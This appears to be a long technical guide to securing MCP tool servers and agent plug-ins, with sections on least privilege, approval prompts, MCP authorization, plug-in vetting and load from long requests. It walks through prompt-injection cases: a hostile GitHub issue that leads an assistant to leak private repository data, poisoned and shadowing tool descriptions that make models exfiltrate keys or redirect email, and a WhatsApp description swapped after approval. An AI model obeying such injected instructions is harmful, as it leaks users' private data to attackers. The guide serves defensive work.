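Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets a model read and change a user's repositories. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue in a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing an injected instruction. The user then asked an assistant, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

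The model read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

Every tool in this sequence worked correctly, so GitHub couldn't remove the problem by correcting the server's code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the underlying condition a "lethal trifecta", in which the model has access to private data, reads text from attackers and can send information out.

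The NSA blames the leak on blanket access, since the user let the tools read and write across public and private repositories. A credential that covered only the public repository would have stopped this leak. Invariant Labs agrees that narrow credentials help but considers them too rigid for agents. It proposes a rule that software outside the model would enforce, blocking any call to a second repository in the same session. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other. As written, it compares only repository calls, so data could still leave through an email tool. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules and published no measurement of this one.

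GitHub later added a narrower protection. In August 2025, it announced that its MCP server now scans tool calls on public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets (GitHub, 2025). The scan can catch a leaked access key, but it would probably have missed the salary and the plan to emigrate that leaked in the demonstration, because they don't look like keys.

### Giving each tool fewer rights

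Least privilege means giving each program only the rights its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out an assistant that can pay refunds. The appliance shop can keep most of the benefit by letting its assistant prepare refunds and having staff pay them.

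| Tool | Rights it keeps | What code outside the model enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_help` | Reading help articles and reviews | No route to customer records |
| `look_up_order` | Reading four columns of the orders table | Only the logged-in customer's orders |
| `issue_refund` | Adding a request to a staff queue | One refund per order, up to the price paid, to the original card |
| `track_parcel` | Sending one tracking number to the courier | The application takes the number from the order, so the model can't write it |

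The shop should start by separating reading from writing. `look_up_order` gets a read-only database account, so an attacker who exploits a flaw to run arbitrary SQL through it still can't alter an order. `issue_refund` uses a different account that can only add rows to the refund queue. If the tools shared one account, each would have the rights of both, regardless of the limits stated in its description.

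A tool's credentials should also be narrow and short-lived. The joint guidance recommends limiting them to exact resources, operations and periods, and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends. A short lifetime mainly reduces the damage from theft, since a credential copied from a log stops working within hours. It does little against prompt injection. A hostile instruction can take effect within seconds, while the credential is still valid, so the narrow scope has to limit the damage.

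Tools also need to check permissions at every call. In one scenario from the guidance, a support agent checks its permissions only when it starts and reuses the result. An attacker who later takes over a scheduling component can call account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request.

Finally, each tool needs to identify the user it is serving, as the rewritten `look_up_order` does through the login session. This also applies when a tool calls another company's service, but the tool shouldn't forward the credential it received. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding lets callers bypass limits the tool was meant to apply, and that requests may then appear in the other service's logs under the wrong program. The tool should instead obtain a separate credential for the outside service, tied to the same user.

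### Keeping private data away from outbound channels

Tools can still leak data in combination, as the shop's original `look_up_order` and `track_parcel` could. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out in a post about tool descriptions that users routinely mix tools from several servers, which makes risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". A team therefore has to check whether the tools in one conversation combine private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel.

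Besides obvious channels like email, a tool can send information out through ones that are easy to overlook, such as a pull request in a public repository, a search query sent to another company, or a web address with data in its path.

Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this attack path. The shop removes the outbound channel by having the application fill in the tracking number itself. It could also stop returning product reviews in conversations that have access to orders, since a customer asking about a late delivery rarely needs them.

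If a service needs all three, the application can track what has entered the conversation. Once the model has read untrusted text, the application blocks every tool that could send data out, or requires a person's approval to use it. This rule is simple to enforce but coarse. An email assistant reads strangers' messages all day, so the rule would almost always apply.

Finer rules depend on where each value in a tool call came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests a design called CaMeL that applies such rules. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts values from untrusted text, such as a date from an email. Ordinary software then runs the program, records the origin of every value and refuses calls that break a written policy. A hostile email can affect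 the value the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, while a system without the defence completed 84%. The loss is about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system could do. Many services could accept that loss, though their tasks may suit the design better or worse than the benchmark's. The guarantee is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool. It also covers only actions, so a hostile page can still produce a false summary.

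### Asking for approval

Some actions are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying money or making private code public. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. System designers or operators should decide which actions qualify, based on impact, likelihood and reversibility, and should never leave that decision to the agent. A model that has read hostile text might otherwise classify the attacker's request as routine.

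The approver also has to be someone whose interests the action could harm. Asking customers to confirm their own refunds protects them from injected instructions, but it doesn't protect the shop if the customer is the attacker. For that, the shop needs approval from a member of staff or a fixed rule about the order.

Frequent approval prompts weaken this control. If an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile, the user sees a hostile request about once every 200 days, after thousands that were safe to approve. The hostile request may also look ordinary. In the GitHub demonstration, reading a repository and opening a pull request were both normal actions for a coding assistant, and only the combination revealed the leak.

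Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default at the time of that demonstration. Invariant Labs states that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this only as the researchers' suspicion. The claim is plausible, but neither account shows how often people approve a harmful call.

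An application should ask for a person's approval rarely and make each request informative. Code can block actions the rules forbid and allow reversible ones within narrow limits, leaving few for a person to judge. The approval dialogue should show the exact action and its arguments, such as "Make repository payroll public", because an injection could manipulate a summary written by the model. An "always allow" option makes sense for reading a public page but shouldn't exist for deleting data.

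The joint guidance also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This control is weaker than it appears if the agents all read the same hostile text, because one injection may fool them all. A second model that sees only the proposed action and the written policy would be harder to manipulate through injected text.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. It recommends (SHOULD) but does not require (MUST) that servers reached over the web follow its rules if they support authorization. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from their environment, which in practice often means a key that the user saved in a settings file.

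When a web server supports authorization, the application first calls it without an access token, a temporary credential unrelated to the tokens of text that models read. The server rejects the call and identifies the authorization server that issues access tokens, along with the permissions, or scopes, that the call needs. The user then signs in through a browser and approves the connection. The application receives an access token and includes it in every later request.

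An MCP server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and must never pass that token on to another service. Without the check, someone with a token for a weather server could use it on a payroll server that trusts the same issuer.

If a later call needs more permission, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope, so that the application can ask the user to grant it. This lets an application start with read access and request write access only when necessary. But under the specification, the application requests its old scopes along with the new ones, so permissions accumulate. An assistant that needed write access once may keep it for the rest of the day, including when it opens a stranger's web page. Short token lifetimes and a separate connection for writing both help.

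The specification also covers a confused deputy that arises during sign-in. An MCP proxy may connect many AI applications to one outside service using a single identity. After a user approves the proxy once, the outside service may store the decision in a browser cookie and skip the consent prompt next time. An attacker can then register a malicious application with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user follows it, the sign-in completes without a consent prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered application before it contacts the outside service.

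Implementers still have to decide what each scope permits, whether a token covers one repository or all of them, and which tools may share a conversation. The tools chapter of Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how applications should ask for approval.

### The July 2026 revision and the NSA's criticisms

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, an application and a server exchanged messages to open a session, and the application included a session number in each later request. Now every request contains what the server needs to process it. According to the release candidate announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project made this change mainly so that any copy of a server could answer any request. The change also means that attackers have no session number to steal.

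A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now creates an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The project's developers consider this an advantage because the model can use the identifier across several tools. But anyone who can influence the model's output may also be able to change the identifier. The server must not treat it as proof of identity, and should store it with the user ID from the verified token so that someone who guesses another customer's identifier can't use it.

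The revision also tightened the sign-in rules. An AI application may use dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a sign-in code issued by an honest one. If the response includes the issuer's name, the application must now compare it with the name it recorded at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) only recommends that servers include the name. The application may proceed if a server neither includes the name nor advertises support for it, so the protection is incomplete for now. Applications must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate.

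The NSA published its criticisms of MCP in May 2026 and cited the November 2025 version of the specification. The MCP project had settled the content of the July revision by 21 May, so the changes in that revision were probably not a response to the NSA. The table compares the NSA's criticisms about permissions with the revised text.

| NSA criticism | What the July revision changed | Answered? |
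|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional, and many servers omit it | Nothing; it remains optional | No |
| Components can't exchange role-based permissions at the start | Clearer rules for requesting extra scopes, and tool names in a header that gateways can check; no standard roles | Partly |
| The protocol can't enforce approval, and a server can change after the user approves it | A new way for servers to request confirmation during a call; no duty to use it or to renew approval after a change | Mostly not |
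| An attacker can hijack a session | No more protocol sessions; stolen access tokens still work | Largely |
| The specification sets no rules for the life of a token | Guidance on requesting refresh tokens; short lifetimes remain a recommendation | Partly |
| Nothing ensures that repeating a call is harmless | No protection, and applications must resend calls whose reply is lost | No |
| Servers aren't isolated from information that the application shares | Nothing | No |
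| Implementers decide what to log | Standard labels for tracing a call across systems; no required audit log | Partly |

The NSA somewhat overstated the problem with tokens when it wrote that the core specification mandated nothing. The specification requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that an application exchanges for new access tokens, whenever the application can't store a secret securely. This rule isn't among the July changes, so it was probably already in force when the NSA made that claim. The agency was right that expiry times were only a recommendation, and they still are.

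Repeated calls are now a more pressing concern. Under the previous version, an application that lost its connection could resume the stream and collect the missing reply. The revision removed that feature, so the application must now send the call again under a new request number. Suppose the shop had kept its original `issue_refund`, which pays customers directly, and the connection broke after the payment but before the reply. The second call would look like a new refund, and the tool would pay the customer twice. The tool can prevent this by recording which orders it has refunded, or by checking an operation number that the application creates once and reuses for every retry.

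The new confirmation feature is useful when the server is honest. The database company Supabase plans to use it before running a query that would delete data, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server may now prompt the user only while it is processing a request from the application, so any question users see should relate to something they or their agent started. A malicious server will not ask for confirmation, so the application still needs its own approval step for dangerous tools.

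Operators can also apply fixed rules based on the tool name in the request header. A gateway can refuse every call to `issue_refund` from customers who haven't logged in, without reading the rest of the request. Servers must reject a request whose header and body don't match. The header doesn't show whether an order belongs to the customer, so the tool has to check that.

None of these changes applies to a server that still runs an older version. Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, and an application may connect to servers running different versions at the same time. An operator therefore has to check which version each server uses, and whether it requires authorization, before relying on any protection in the July text.

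## Choosing third-party plug-ins and watching them for changes

The model reads every tool description, so the developer of a third-party plug-in can influence the model even if no one calls the plug-in's tools. The developer can also change a description after the operator has approved it, give a tool the same name as someone else's, or put malicious code in the package. A check that catches one of these attacks may miss the others.

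### Hostile descriptions

A hostile tool description contains instructions to the model that are unrelated to the tool's job. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested such descriptions in the desktop applications Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline.

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a tool description that makes the model gather data and pass it to the attacker's tool. Li and Gao wrote such a description for a tool that adds two numbers. In it, they instructed the model to read a private key from the user's disk and supply it as an extra argument. The application read the file with its built-in file tool, then sent the key to the attacker's server along with the numbers.

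In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. The description of Li and Gao's addition tool included a false recipient for emails, and the model put that address into calls to a legitimate email tool on a different server. Three of the four applications showed only a short summary by default, so the user could see that an email had been sent but not where. The courier could reach the appliance shop's refunds in the same way, through the description of `track_parcel`.

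Li and Gao ran each poisoning test five times on ten pairs of application and model. On average, hostile descriptions succeeded in 75% of attempts, and hostile error messages returned by a tool succeeded in 88%. These rates are weak evidence about current models, because Li and Gao aimed to show that the attacks were feasible and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal but followed them anyway, so an operator can't assume that a model will refuse instructions it recognises as suspicious.

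### Descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combined a malicious tool description with a later change. The researchers connected an assistant to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a second server, which they controlled, that offered a fact of the day. The second server's tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The next time that server started, it supplied a new description with instructions for the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to another number and attach the user's chat history. The assistant didn't notify the user of the change.

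The legitimate WhatsApp server then sent the stolen messages using the user's own access. The attack did not need to call the fact tool, so a sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped it. The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialogue showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the chat history far to the right, out of view. The leak covered only chats that the model had already read in that conversation. Invariant Labs does not report a success rate.

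In a second experiment, the researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, which got the assistant to leak the user's contacts without any hostile server. They found this harder, but it means that limits on what each tool can do are still needed even when plug-ins are carefully vetted.

Harmless changes are common, which makes hostile ones harder to notice. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 51% had changed their listed description, packages or addresses. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. A stable registry name, which operators often trust, offers little protection, since 370 servers moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a migration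 from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool descriptions, which models read, so nobody can use it to measure how often they change.

### Tools and servers with the same name

An application may connect to two servers that both offer a tool called `send_email`. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name so that the model could choose between them. But in Li and Gao's tests, Cursor ignored this prefix when it made the call and always ran the first matching tool in its list, so a message could go to the wrong server even when the model had chosen correctly. An application can avoid this by using both the server's name and the tool's name to identify the tool until the call is complete, or by refusing to load tools with duplicate names.

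Attackers can also give a server a name that resembles a well-known one, or take over the well-known name itself. Many public directories store only a link to a GitHub repository. If the owner deletes or renames their account, someone else may be able to register the old account name and put a different server at the same link. Among 52,539 listings in four directories, Li and Gao found 212 at risk because of deleted accounts and 304 because of renamed ones. They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had mistakenly published in sample settings on one directory, mcp.so. Five still worked, and an attacker could have used such a token to alter the owner's server.

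### Malicious code in a package

The package postmark-mcp let an assistant send email through Postmark, a mail-delivery company. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, its publisher had copied a legitimate GitHub project of the same name and put the copy on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. Koi Security, which found the attack, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email.

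ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports 1,643 downloads of the package before it was removed from npm. The public database entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed nine days later. The number of victims is unknown because one organisation may download a package many times and some of the 1,643 downloads were of clean versions.

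The server added the extra recipient after the model had requested an ordinary email, so the theft didn't depend on the model, and an approval dialogue would have shown nothing wrong. Comparing tool descriptions before and after the update would not have revealed the new line either. A firewall would probably have missed the blind copy too, because it could travel through Postmark's service with the original email.

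### How many plug-ins are hostile

Researchers studied these risks before MCP existed. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner worked out how users, plug-ins and the ChatGPT platform could attack one another, then found examples among OpenAI's plug-ins that showed the potential for such attacks. They didn't establish that the developers meant harm or measure what share of plug-ins were malicious.

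Surveys of MCP servers have found very few openly hostile descriptions. Li and Gao's scanner flagged 18 suspicious or vulnerable descriptions among servers from four directories. Kraishan's scanner found none, and Kraishan puts the upper limit at about 0.03% of 14,353 servers. That limit is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and using that number as the base raises the limit to about 0.09%. Neither limit covers disguised instructions, which pattern matching can miss.

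There is more evidence of malicious agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. Like a tool description, the instructions enter the model's input, and the agent may run the scripts on the user's machine. Four studies report very different rates:

- *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities, which honest authors can also create. *SkillProbe* (2026) gives its overall result.
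- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted skills as malicious only after confirming what they did.
- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), from the security company Snyk, reported both confirmed malicious payloads and critical security issues.
- *Context Matters* (2026) gives the share of skills that marketplaces' own scanners marked as suspicious.

| Study | Sample | Result |
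|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, December 2025 | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 157 confirmed malicious (0.16%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | 76 confirmed malicious payloads (about 1.9%); 13.4% of skills with a critical issue |
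| *Context Matters* | Skills on three marketplaces | Marked as suspicious: 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh, 6% on SkillsDirectory |

Differences between marketplaces alone cannot explain a gap as large as the one between 46.8% and 0.16%. Many of the scanners' warnings are probably false positives, though a study that confirms behaviour will also miss skills that stay harmless during the test. Studies can also miss skills that have been deleted. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of the initial collection, because their repositories had disappeared, and malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear.

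A few publishers can also change the rates considerably. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills planted in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the marketplace. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026 and found that one publisher had 266 of them, while the median publisher had one. An average rate across marketplaces can therefore be far too low for a marketplace under attack.

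### The risk of combining servers

The security company Pynt estimated in 2025 that a single MCP server has a 9% chance of being exploitable and a set of ten has a 92% chance. Pynt examined the capabilities of 281 servers, looking for sets that could both take in untrusted text and do something sensitive, such as running code. The percentages therefore measure how likely dangerous combinations of capabilities are, not how often attackers succeed. If each server carried an independent 9% risk, a set of ten would have only a 61% chance of being exploitable, so the rest of the 92% has to come from servers that are dangerous only in combination.

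*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) allows a rough check using a stricter definition. Of its 1,360 servers, 121 could bring in outside text, 149 could read private data and 89 could send data over the network. Only two servers, or 0.15%, could do all three. If someone picked ten of these servers at random and the capabilities were spread independently, the ten together would have all three about 20% of the time. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, with 370 servers reported to have at least one of these capabilities but only 359 in the three groups combined, though this hardly affects the estimate.

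This supports Pynt's claim that risk rises steeply, but it doesn't support 92% as a general figure. Real users also don't choose servers at random. Someone who connects email, a web browser and private files has all three capabilities with only a few servers, while ten calculator servers would add none of them.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

An application communicates with a local MCP server through standard input and output, or stdio. To start the server, the application runs a command from its settings, such as `python myapp.py`. The official development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application gets an error only after the command has run.

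OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, calls this an architectural flaw in MCP. To exploit it, an attacker must control the command or its arguments. According to the security company Cantina, this can happen when a product lets the model, a writable settings file or data from a user influence them. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names products with each of these problems.

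| How an attacker could set the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through the MCP settings, without logging in | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat |
| Through the MCP settings, after logging in | LiteLLM, LangBot, Bisheng |
| Through the arguments of a permitted program | Upsonic, Flowise |
| By changing a network request to select stdio, which the settings page didn't offer | DocsGPT, Letta |
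| Through injected text that made a coding assistant edit its settings | Windsurf |

OX ran commands on six live platforms. LiteLLM and DocsGPT released fixes, while Upsonic added a warning. One OX page lists Bisheng as patched, but OX's advisory lists all versions as affected. OX also considers Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot vulnerable, but these require at least one approval from the user before the settings change.

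ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply to OX: "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic's reason was that the user has to approve the change to the settings file. This answers the complaint about most coding assistants, although approval means little if the assistant doesn't show what will change. In LangFlow, however, a stranger could run a command on someone else's server without the owner's approval. OX says Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking the input in such cases.

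The project's security policy argues more generally that a local server can already run code on the user's machine "by virtue of being run". Model Context Protocol states that the stdio transport is not a sandbox, and its security guidance requires applications with one-click installation to show the user the whole command and get their consent before running it.

OX's researchers reply that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that the kits accept only commands from a list the developer has prepared, or require an explicit "dangerous mode" setting for anything else. SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* considers Anthropic's view of developers' responsibility fair, but takes the number of successful attacks as evidence that developers aren't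 meeting that responsibility.

Anthropic is right that this transport is meant to start programs. The kit also can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. OX has a good case for a safer default, because an explicit setting would at least warn a developer who was about to connect a web form to a command. But OX overstates the effect when it claims that changing the kits would have instantly protected millions of users. A product that lets users add their own servers might turn the dangerous mode on, and the figure of 150 million downloads includes software in which only the developer can set the command. A list of permitted programs isn't enough either, since OX got past Flowise's list by putting a command in the arguments of a permitted program.

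An operator can avoid the problem by storing both the command and its arguments in settings that neither users nor the model can change. If the product must accept new servers from users, the code that receives the request should reject stdio. Removing the stdio option only from the settings page didn't protect DocsGPT or Letta.

### Vetting a plug-in

The shop should first confirm who owns the plug-in. A directory listing is weak evidence, since OX placed a malicious test entry in nine of the 11 directories it tried. The supposed owner's website is a better source. Postmark says it had not published an MCP server on npm, so a customer who checked with the company could have avoided the copy. The shop should also find out who fixes security flaws and how quickly, because flaws discovered in an abandoned plug-in will stay unfixed. GitHub stars are a poor substitute for these checks, as Kraishan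 found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of security warnings about it. Checking the owner won't help if the genuine owner turns hostile or loses control of the account.

The next step is code review. The reviewer should read the package that the shop will install, since it may differ from the code in the public repository. The review should cover outgoing connections, commands and access to credentials, as well as coding flaws. It should also include every tool description and the text that explains each argument. For an update, the reviewer can compare the new version with the approved one, which would have made the extra line in postmark-mcp much easier to find. A review can still miss disguised code or a malicious dependency, and the shop can't read the code on the courier's remote server.

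The next step is to pin the plug-in and the packages it depends on to exact versions and their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Li and Gao point out that npx, a common program for starting servers, fetches the newest version each time if the settings specify "latest". A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious update automatically, but someone who first installed 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. Pinned plug-ins also miss security updates until someone reviews and installs them. For a remote server, the shop can pin the address but not the code behind it.

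The shop should keep a copy of the approved tool descriptions and compare it with what the server sends:

```python
def fingerprint(tools):
    ordered = sorted(tools, key=lambda tool: tool["name"])
    text = json.dumps(ordered, sort_keys=True)
    return sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

tools = server.list_tools()
if fingerprint(tools) != approved_fingerprint:
    alert(server.name, approved_tools, tools)
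    tools = []
```

The fingerprint covers names, descriptions and argument formats, because the model reads all of them. If anything changes, the application withholds that server's tools and sends both versions to a reviewer. The check must use the same list the application is about to give the model, because a separate monitor that fetches the list once a day could receive a harmless version while selected users get a hostile one. Most alerts will probably concern harmless edits, so reviewers need to see exactly what changed. The comparison can't detect a description that was hostile when the shop approved it, a hostile tool result, or new behaviour behind an unchanged description.

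Before approving the plug-in, the shop should try it on an isolated machine with invented customers and test accounts. Testers should record its network connections and the full arguments of every tool call, including calls to other plug-ins. For an email tool, they should also inspect the delivered messages and their recipients. They should restart the server several times, since the WhatsApp attack began on the second start. Even a long trial can miss an attack that needs a specific trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives an example of a tool description that makes the model send out the conversation only after the user types a phrase such as "thank you". Other attacks could be triggered by text in the format of a real access key, which invented data might not contain.

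An internal registry should list each approved plug-in with its owner, version, hash, descriptions, permissions and last review date. The application, or a gateway in front of the tools, should block connections to anything not in the registry. These controls won't cover a plug-in that an employee adds to an assistant on a personal laptop. Two plug-ins that were approved separately can also be dangerous together, so each entry should list which others may be used in the same conversation.

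The shop also needs a way to remove a plug-in quickly. All 157 malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* were removed from the marketplaces after the researchers reported them, but users still had to remove installed copies themselves. The shop should disconnect the server, uninstall the package and revoke every credential it could have read. It should also end open conversations and check any stored memory for text from the plug-in. All four applications in Li and Gao's tests tried to call tools that users had already removed, because the model found them in the conversation history. If a malicious local server has run outside a sandbox, the safest course is to rebuild the machine, since the server may have left other programs behind. These steps don't recover data the plug-in has already sent out, so the shop should keep its logs to work out what was lost.

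## Working out how much load one request can create

Vetting tools and limiting their permissions protects data and accounts, but it doesn't stop a request from using too much of the hardware. To set sensible limits, an operator has to know how much work one request can cause, and the size of the request doesn't predict that well.

Suppose two customers each send the shop's assistant a message of 60 characters. One asks whether a kettle is in stock, and the model answers in 20 tokens. The other asks for a detailed comparison of every kettle, and the model writes 4,000 tokens. Both messages add about the same amount of network traffic, but the second answer takes 200 times as many decoding steps. A short message can also include a setting that makes a model reason for longer before answering, or the ID of a stored conversation that the application then loads in full.

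*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that exploit such differences. In a latency attack, a single well-formed input of normal size causes far more computation than usual. Filters that count requests or measure their size often let it through.

### Prefill and decode

During prefill, when the inference server reads the input, it can process many tokens in parallel, so the accelerator spends most of this phase calculating. The work grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, and faster for very long inputs because of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the work of attention.

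During decode, the server makes another pass through the model for every token of the answer. In each pass, the accelerator has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that Nvidia's H100 accelerator can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for a single user takes only about one operation per byte, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

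### How much memory a request needs

For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens need for attention. The server keeps them in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again at every step. The cache grows with each token, and the server normally frees a request's share only when the request ends. For most models, its size follows from a short formula:

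`bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value`

The 2 covers the key and the value. A layer is one of the model's successive processing stages, a key-value head is one of several sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the number of values in each list. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each value in 2 bytes:

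`2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token`

A request with 8,000 tokens of input and output combined therefore needs 2.6 GB by the time it finishes, and one with 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB. Suppose a company runs this model itself and has 320 GB left for the cache after loading the 140 GB of weights. That holds about 977,000 tokens, enough for 122 requests of 8,000 tokens or 7 of 128,000.

These numbers depend heavily on the model. The table applies the same 320 GB pool to four models, using figures from Singh and *KV-LTM* (2026).

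| Model | Bytes per token | Requests of 8,000 tokens | Requests of 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 516,096 | 77 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 327,680 | 122 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 305 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type | 70,272 | 569 | 35 |

DeepSeek's models store keys and values in compressed form, so calculating their cache size requires a different formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs only 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. Some other models keep only the most recent tokens in the cache, which limits the memory each request can use.

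The number of tokens in a sentence also varies between models. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured three models of similar size and found that they used between 56 and 512 KiB of memory per token, as the formula predicts. Because the models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, their memory use for it differed by a factor of up to 22. An operator should therefore count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, rather than estimate the count from the number of characters.

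Servers also differ in how well they use the pool. If a server reserves memory for the longest possible answer, much of the pool stays empty. Singh cites measurements in which such servers wasted 60 to 80% of the pool. Servers such as vLLM instead allocate memory in small blocks as an answer grows, and waste less than 4%.

Requests that begin with the same text can share that part of the cache. If the first 6,000 of each request's 8,000 tokens are the same instructions and tool descriptions, the pool holds 485 requests instead of 122. Sharing saves no space for the answers or for text that an attacker changes from one request to the next.

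### Batches and queues

Decoding for one user leaves the chip mostly idle, so servers decode for many users at once. In each step, the server reads the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch. With continuous batching, a new request can join as soon as there is room, without waiting for the batch to finish.

The requests share the weights, but the server must read each request's cache at every step. When the company's pool is full, the server reads 140 GB of weights and 320 GB of cache per step, so the cache makes up about 70% of the data read. One customer's long request therefore slows other customers' answers. *MosaicKV* (2026) reports that attention takes 84.7% of the time between two tokens when requests reach 128,000 tokens.

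Long inputs cause delays too, because prefill and decode often share the same steps. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) models a step's duration using the total input tokens processed and total cache read across the batch. Many servers split long inputs into chunks so that other users' answers can continue in between. This spreads the delay over more steps but doesn't remove the work. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, used 512-token chunks in their tests.

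When the pool is full, new requests wait in a queue. If answers already in progress outgrow the pool, the server may have to move some of the cache to slower memory or recompute it later.

### Calculating how many requests are in progress

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives the average number of requests in a system:

`requests in progress = arrival rate × average time each takes`

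Suppose the company's server receives ten requests a second. Each has 7,400 tokens of input and a 600-token answer, which takes 12 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second if prefill time is negligible. On average, then, 120 requests are in progress at once, just below the limit of 122.

If 5% of the requests instead produce 16,000 tokens and last 320 seconds each, the average time rises to 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 320 = 27.4 seconds, and the number in progress rises to 274. The pool overflows in less than half a minute, even though requests arrive no faster. The 5% is invented, but a small number of requests that produce long answers can severely slow a server in practice. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cut a test server's throughput to as little as 1% of its normal level with a few such requests a minute.

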